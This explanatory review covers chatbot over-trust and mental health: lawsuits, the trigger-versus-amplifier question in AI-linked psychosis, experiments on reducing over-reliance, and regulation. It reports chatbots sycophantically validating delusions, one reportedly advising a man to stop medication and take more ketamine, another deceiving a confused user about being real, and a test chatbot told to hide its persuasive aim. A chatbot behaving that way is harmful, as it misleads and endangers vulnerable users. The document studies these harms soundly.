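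Two suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The suits allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him and, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". Adams's estate is suing in state court and Soelberg's estate in federal court. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead, according to the Daily Journal (2026).

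On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Two days later, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

The rulings described so far settle where and how the cases will proceed, not whether ChatGPT harmed anyone. Even if a case reaches a verdict, a civil court will decide only what probably happened to one person, which won't show how often chatbots make people ill.

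### Trigger, amplifier or coincidence

More than a billion people now use AI, and some of them would become psychotic or suicidal in any given year even if chatbots had no effect. At a realistic rate of 25 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people each year, a billion users would have 250,000 first episodes a year, or about 4,800 a week. Many of those people will have used a chatbot shortly beforehand. Coincidence alone could therefore produce far more cases than the few dozen that have appeared in lawsuits and publications.

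But by the same arithmetic, a real effect could easily go unnoticed. If chatbots raised the number of first episodes by a tenth, 25,000 more people would become ill each year, and each case would look just like the others. Ordinary trials wouldn't detect the increase. At this rate, a four-week trial with 981 people, the size of the one by Fang and colleagues, would have about a one in 50 chance of including even one first episode.

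Illness can also drive chatbot use. A person with mania sleeps little and has a lot to say, so sending 1,400 messages in 48 hours could be a symptom of mania as well as a cause. Someone who has begun to fear the neighbours may avoid friends who argue with him and turn to a chatbot that doesn't. The young man described by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas believed in his coded messages before he began spending his evenings talking to a chatbot.

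A chatbot is a trigger if the person would not have become ill at that time without it. It is an amplifier if the person would have become ill anyway, but less severely or for less time. It is a coincidence if the illness would have run the same course without it.

| Evidence | Trigger | Amplifier | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs matched to the dates of symptoms | Heavy use comes before any symptoms | Symptoms come first and worsen as the chatbot agrees | No link between its replies and later symptoms |
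| First episodes in the whole population | Rise as chatbot use spreads | Little change | No change |
| Severity in users and similar non-users | May not differ | Worse in users | Same |
| A developer makes its model less agreeable | Fewer new cases | Milder cases | No change |

So far, the evidence fits amplification best. Bergson and colleagues counted six times as many amplifier cases as catalyst cases, and in several case reports the chatbot's replies plainly supported the delusion. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a plausible mechanism in which a user's existing vulnerability combines with the model's sycophancy and invented facts. *The Parallel Consultation* describes a similar theory, the "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot that adapts to the user's language and history helps to build the delusion rather than just failing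 to correct it. But it cautions that the current evidence can only suggest such mechanisms and can't prove that they cause or worsen psychosis.

The timing of the Vanderbilt cases suggests, but only weakly, a link to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model with documented sycophancy. Notes on 24 of the 28 cases date from after its release in May 2024. But that period covers 23 of the study's 40 months, and in that time more people began using chatbots and more doctors learned to ask about them.

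An experiment could test the amplification of delusions without exposing anyone to a flattering chatbot. The preprint of the Danish study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, suggests that some patients would probably benefit from using chatbots less or not at all. Researchers could take patients who already use chatbots heavily, offer a random half of them help with cutting down, and compare how strongly the two halves hold their delusions some weeks later.

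A chatbot can harm a man with psychosis, whatever caused his illness, if he follows its advice to stop taking his medication. *Lost in Delusion* lists a reported case of this kind, in which the chatbot also told the man to take more ketamine and cut all social ties.

### People whom chatbots help

*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* cites evaluations suggesting that Woebot and Wysa, two chatbots designed for mental health support, may ease depression and anxiety. Both can lead users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, so they are built to help people question unhelpful thoughts rather than to agree with them. The evidence is preliminary, and it doesn't carry over to general chatbots that people confide in.

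The Danish records also include patients who used general chatbots in ways that may have helped, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Østergaard is unimpressed by the trials so far of chatbots as therapists, and urges caution for people with severe illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. These positions are compatible because a patient listener may help someone with mild anxiety, even if having one available at any hour may not help someone with mania.

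The hardest cases are the people in Sharma and colleagues' study who were in a suicidal crisis and refused to call a helpline or tell anyone they knew. Claude suggested other help, sometimes they replied angrily, and it remained their only contact. The transcripts can't show whether talking to Claude kept them safe for the night or made it easier for them to avoid calling anyone.

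## What reduces over-trust

A person who trusts chatbots less will accept fewer wrong answers, but may also reject more right ones. Yazan and colleagues found that participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A useful remedy therefore has to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, not just lower their trust. This matters most for people with no other contact, like some participants in Sharma and colleagues' study. Researchers have mostly tested remedies on adults from online survey panels, not on people chosen because they were lonely or isolated.

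### Making people answer first, or wait

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Someone who already has an answer in mind will notice when the machine's answer is different, and has a reason to look more closely.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 Americans. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI system made suggestions, and one in four was wrong. Some people had to answer before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. In the comparison designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

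When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people followed it in picking the ingredient 64 per cent of the time in the comparison designs and 48 per cent in the forcing designs. The three forcing designs did about equally well. People picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time in the comparison designs and 27 per cent in the forcing designs, but people with no AI got it right 49 per cent of the time on the same questions.

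Over all the questions, accuracy barely changed (56 per cent without forcing, 57 with it). Those averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent on the questions where the suggestion was right. It gained 19 points on each wrong suggestion and lost about five on each right one. If p is the share of suggestions that are wrong, forcing improves overall accuracy only when

19 × p > 5 × (1 − p)

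which means that p must be above about 21 per cent. This is a rough figure, because the five-point loss is small enough to be partly chance. But a chatbot that is wrong on one everyday question in 20 is far below that threshold, so forcing people to think about every answer would probably do more harm than good unless the errors were much more serious than the lost right answers. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to help.

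Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. When the suggestions were wrong, people did best with the designs they liked least, so companies have little commercial reason to adopt them.

Forcing may help some people more than others, but the evidence for a difference is weak. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into two halves by how much they enjoyed effortful thinking, and concluded that the gains went mostly to the half who enjoyed it more. With forcing, that half followed wrong suggestions 57 per cent of the time, down from 77. In the other half, the figure fell from 50 to 37 per cent, which was not statistically significant. However, both halves got significantly better at picking the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points.

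Later experiments applied the idea to language models. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI system's plan for a piece of writing. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to their mental load. Participants thought considering what would happen if a step changed was more helpful, but it worked less well. Combining the two exercises may have been worse than using one.

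Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 Americans to solve logic problems from a law-school admission test and estimate how many objects, such as chickpeas, were in a picture. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o that was bad half the time, and answered again. One group got plain advice. The others got advice with a disclaimer, with the words the model was least sure of highlighted, or with the final answer left out so that they had to work it out from the reasoning.

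The table shows how often people followed good advice and resisted bad advice when the advice differed from their own answer. In the estimation task, any movement towards the advice counts as following it.

| | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: resisted bad advice | Estimation: followed good advice | Estimation: resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
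| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

Leaving the final answer out of the advice helped people resist bad advice on both tasks, but on the estimation task they also used good advice much less. People given this version spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first answer, as those given plain advice.

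Losing good advice does more harm to people with no other source of help. In the earlier example, the man with nobody to ask gets 60 of 100 questions right alone and 90 if he follows a chatbot, while the woman with helpful friends gets 80 right without the chatbot and 93 with it. If extra steps make each of them go without the chatbot on 20 questions of average difficulty, he loses six right answers and she loses fewer than three.

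### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source makes it easier to check an answer without another person's help. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links with 308 Americans. The researchers asked hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and showed an AI answer with each one. Half of the AI answers were wrong.

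When the researchers added three links to a bare answer, agreement with wrong answers fell from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent, and agreement with right ones rose from 67.2 to 73.4 per cent. Few other remedies have improved both figures. When the answer also included an explanation, the links reduced agreement with wrong answers only from 82.8 to 76.9 per cent and hardly changed agreement with right ones. Explanations without links increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.

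Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI answer was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who saw links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may simply have been more careful, and they spent about a minute longer on each question. The links were real and mostly accurate, but invented or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more credible.

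Contradictions within an answer can also alert readers to errors. One answer said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers that contradicted themselves and 83.3 per cent of those that didn't. Only three of the 12 wrong answers had a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them at random, so something else about those questions could explain the gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, though this wouldn't help with wrong answers that are consistent.

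### Warnings and training

The disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' experiment told people to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". On the logic problems, it was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice. But this was one positive result among several comparisons, and the disclaimer did not clearly help on the estimation task. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) takes the experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

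A warning is easy to add, but users may soon stop noticing it, as they may with a hedge on every answer. It can also shift blame onto the user. RMIT Vietnam's *Living safely with AI* describes the "moral crumple zone", anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term for the way people take the blame when an automated system fails. If a chatbot tells users to verify everything, its developer can say that the woman with the cold had been warned. But the warning is little help to a user who has no good way to verify the answer.

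Teaching people how chatbots work has had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned some final-year high-school students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1 per cent of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not significantly reduce that share. Students who read it also ignored more of the correct recommendations, according to the University of Warwick's summary of the study.

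Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop in which 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 tried out prompts, judged the replies and revised their prompts. Two days later, they and 40 pupils who had not attended solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

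Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7 per cent for the other pupils. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the others. They were not reliably more likely to reject good prompts, so the training doesn't seem to have made them suspicious of prompts in general.

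However, Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomizing individual pupils, and another 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The test also measured whether pupils noticed a badly posed question, which is a different skill from noticing a well-written false answer. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, faulty recommendations misled even the trained physicians.

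Teaching people more about AI does not necessarily reduce their trust in it more than a simpler lesson would. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. They scored higher on AI literacy afterwards than 133 people in a control group (55.2 against 51.4), but trust fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both had learned about AI's limitations.

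### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some laws require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, on the theory that people who remember this will be less likely to be influenced by the chatbot or become attached to it. In the earlier experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that labelling advice as coming from an AI gave no such protection.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an AI label in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label shown before and throughout the chat. Nearly all participants in both groups already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot, so the label gave them no new information.

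A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including what it should argue for and that it should hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder. Similarly, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI writing tool when told it might have its own values.

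Most chatbots have tendencies that users may not know about, such as an inclination to agree with them. A notice about this inclination might reduce over-trust more than a notice that the chatbot is a machine, but researchers would need to test whether it also led people to discount justified agreement.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding lonely users a chatbot isn't human could even hurt them. Their February 2026 opinion paper is described in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They point out that people form strong attachments to companions they know are not human. Some confide in a chatbot precisely because a machine won't judge them or gossip, and confiding increases closeness. A reminder may also distress someone who feels the chatbot is their only support. They fear that, in the most extreme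 case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot.

These are reasons for concern, not measured effects of reminders, and the researchers want studies of when reminders help and when to pause them. But Thongbue Wongbandue's case shows the danger of a chatbot deceiving a confused person who asks whether it is real. A chatbot can say it is an AI when asked without interrupting every lonely user who already knows.

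### Breaks and referrals to people

Break prompts interrupt a long session and give the user a chance to sleep, reflect or contact someone. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in August 2025. The evidence for them is indirect, and some of it suggests they would miss many of the people they are meant to help.

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, those who were dependent on chatbots reported using them several times a day. Frequency of use and changes in use over time seemed to be better signs of dependence than session length. A person who opens a chatbot 20 times a day for five minutes would never see a prompt that appears after three hours. Even the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged far less than three hours a day.

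Prompts to stop could reach someone in a manic episode who stays up all night sending messages, but that person may be the least willing to stop. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that rules should be based on a person's use over time instead of single sessions. It also recommends telling new users that chatbots may change whom they turn to for support. Tracking use over time would require keeping a record of people's emotional conversations, which many users might reasonably refuse.

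Referring users to other people could do more, because a person can keep them company and also correct the chatbot's mistakes. The student texting trial described by UBC Psychology is evidence for the benefit of human contact, but it doesn't show that people seek that contact when a chatbot suggests it. In Sharma and colleagues' study, some users in crisis refused to follow such suggestions.

Referring people too often would also waste their time. In the earlier example, a woman of 80 asked about her medication, one answer in 20 was wrong, she accepted 60 per cent of the errors, and each error she accepted did harm equivalent to losing 200 minutes. Suppose she can ring a pharmacist in eight minutes and the pharmacist catches nine errors in ten. The call saves her 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 200 = 5.4 minutes on average, less than the eight minutes it takes. If the harm were equivalent to losing 5,000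 minutes, as with the double dose of paracetamol, the call would save her 135 minutes on average. If the chatbot tells her to ask a pharmacist only when the stakes are high, she has a reason to follow that advice.

### Training models to agree less

Changing the model could help people who are too tired, ill or confused to check its answers themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the training rewards to penalise unwarranted certainty, and asking human raters for feedback that encourages a better balance.

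Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a less agreeable chatbot would leave users more willing to make amends after a quarrel but less inclined to use the chatbot again. A developer could therefore lose users by making its model more candid. A chatbot that automatically disagreed would be no better, since users would learn as little from it as from one that automatically agreed.

OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules against some kinds of dependence on their models. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The section discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the model. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. Under the constitution,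 Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

Anthropic's test is whether users would, on reflection, approve of how they rely on a chatbot. This lets people make their own choices, but some reliance clearly fails the test. For example, users in Sharma and colleagues' study said they depended on Claude too much.

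Developers test whether models follow such rules by grading their replies in difficult conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply in 97 per cent of hard test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI's own automated grader produced these scores, which measure the model's replies and don't show whether users became less dependent.

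Outside researchers are building tests too. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked more than 30 psychologists which patterns in chatbot conversations worried them most, then discussed the results with safety staff at several AI companies. The test covers behaviours that research on human relationships links to liking and attachment. The paper does not claim that a single bad reply harms anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend checking whether people are better off days or weeks after they receive advice.

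### The law

RMIT Vietnam cites the European Union's AI Act as a law that addresses automation bias directly. Article 14 mentions the bias by name and requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants or marking exams. The article would protect a job applicant from a recruiter who carelessly relies on such software, but it would not protect someone who asks a general chatbot about a cold remedy.

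Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as recruitment, they would then apply from December 2027 at the latest.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers all chatbots. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The article doesn't mention isolation or loneliness. A regulator could argue that isolation is a "social situation", but the examples in the Act's preamble are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. Even if isolation qualified, an unintentional error about paracetamol would be hard to describe as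 exploitation.

Article 50, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Providers are exempt where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but a confused user may not notice what such a person would.

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025, according to *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026). Companions must disclose that they are not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a way to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

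California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a similar rule about suicide. It also requires a notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. Users known to be under 18 must by default get a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Neither law requires a companion to be accurate. *EUDAIMONIA* notes that legislators in New York and Nebraska introduced further bills in 2026 in response to worries about young users.

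In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI that address isolation more directly. The draft would forbid companies from designing these services to replace social contact or encourage dependence. Services would have to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human would have to take over if a user explicitly threatened suicide. Companies would also have to guide older users to name an emergency contact, which could give an isolated person someone to notice when things go wrong.

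Regulators have also used older laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for breaches of privacy law that included having no effective age checks. That September, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The order was not a finding that any of them had broken the law.
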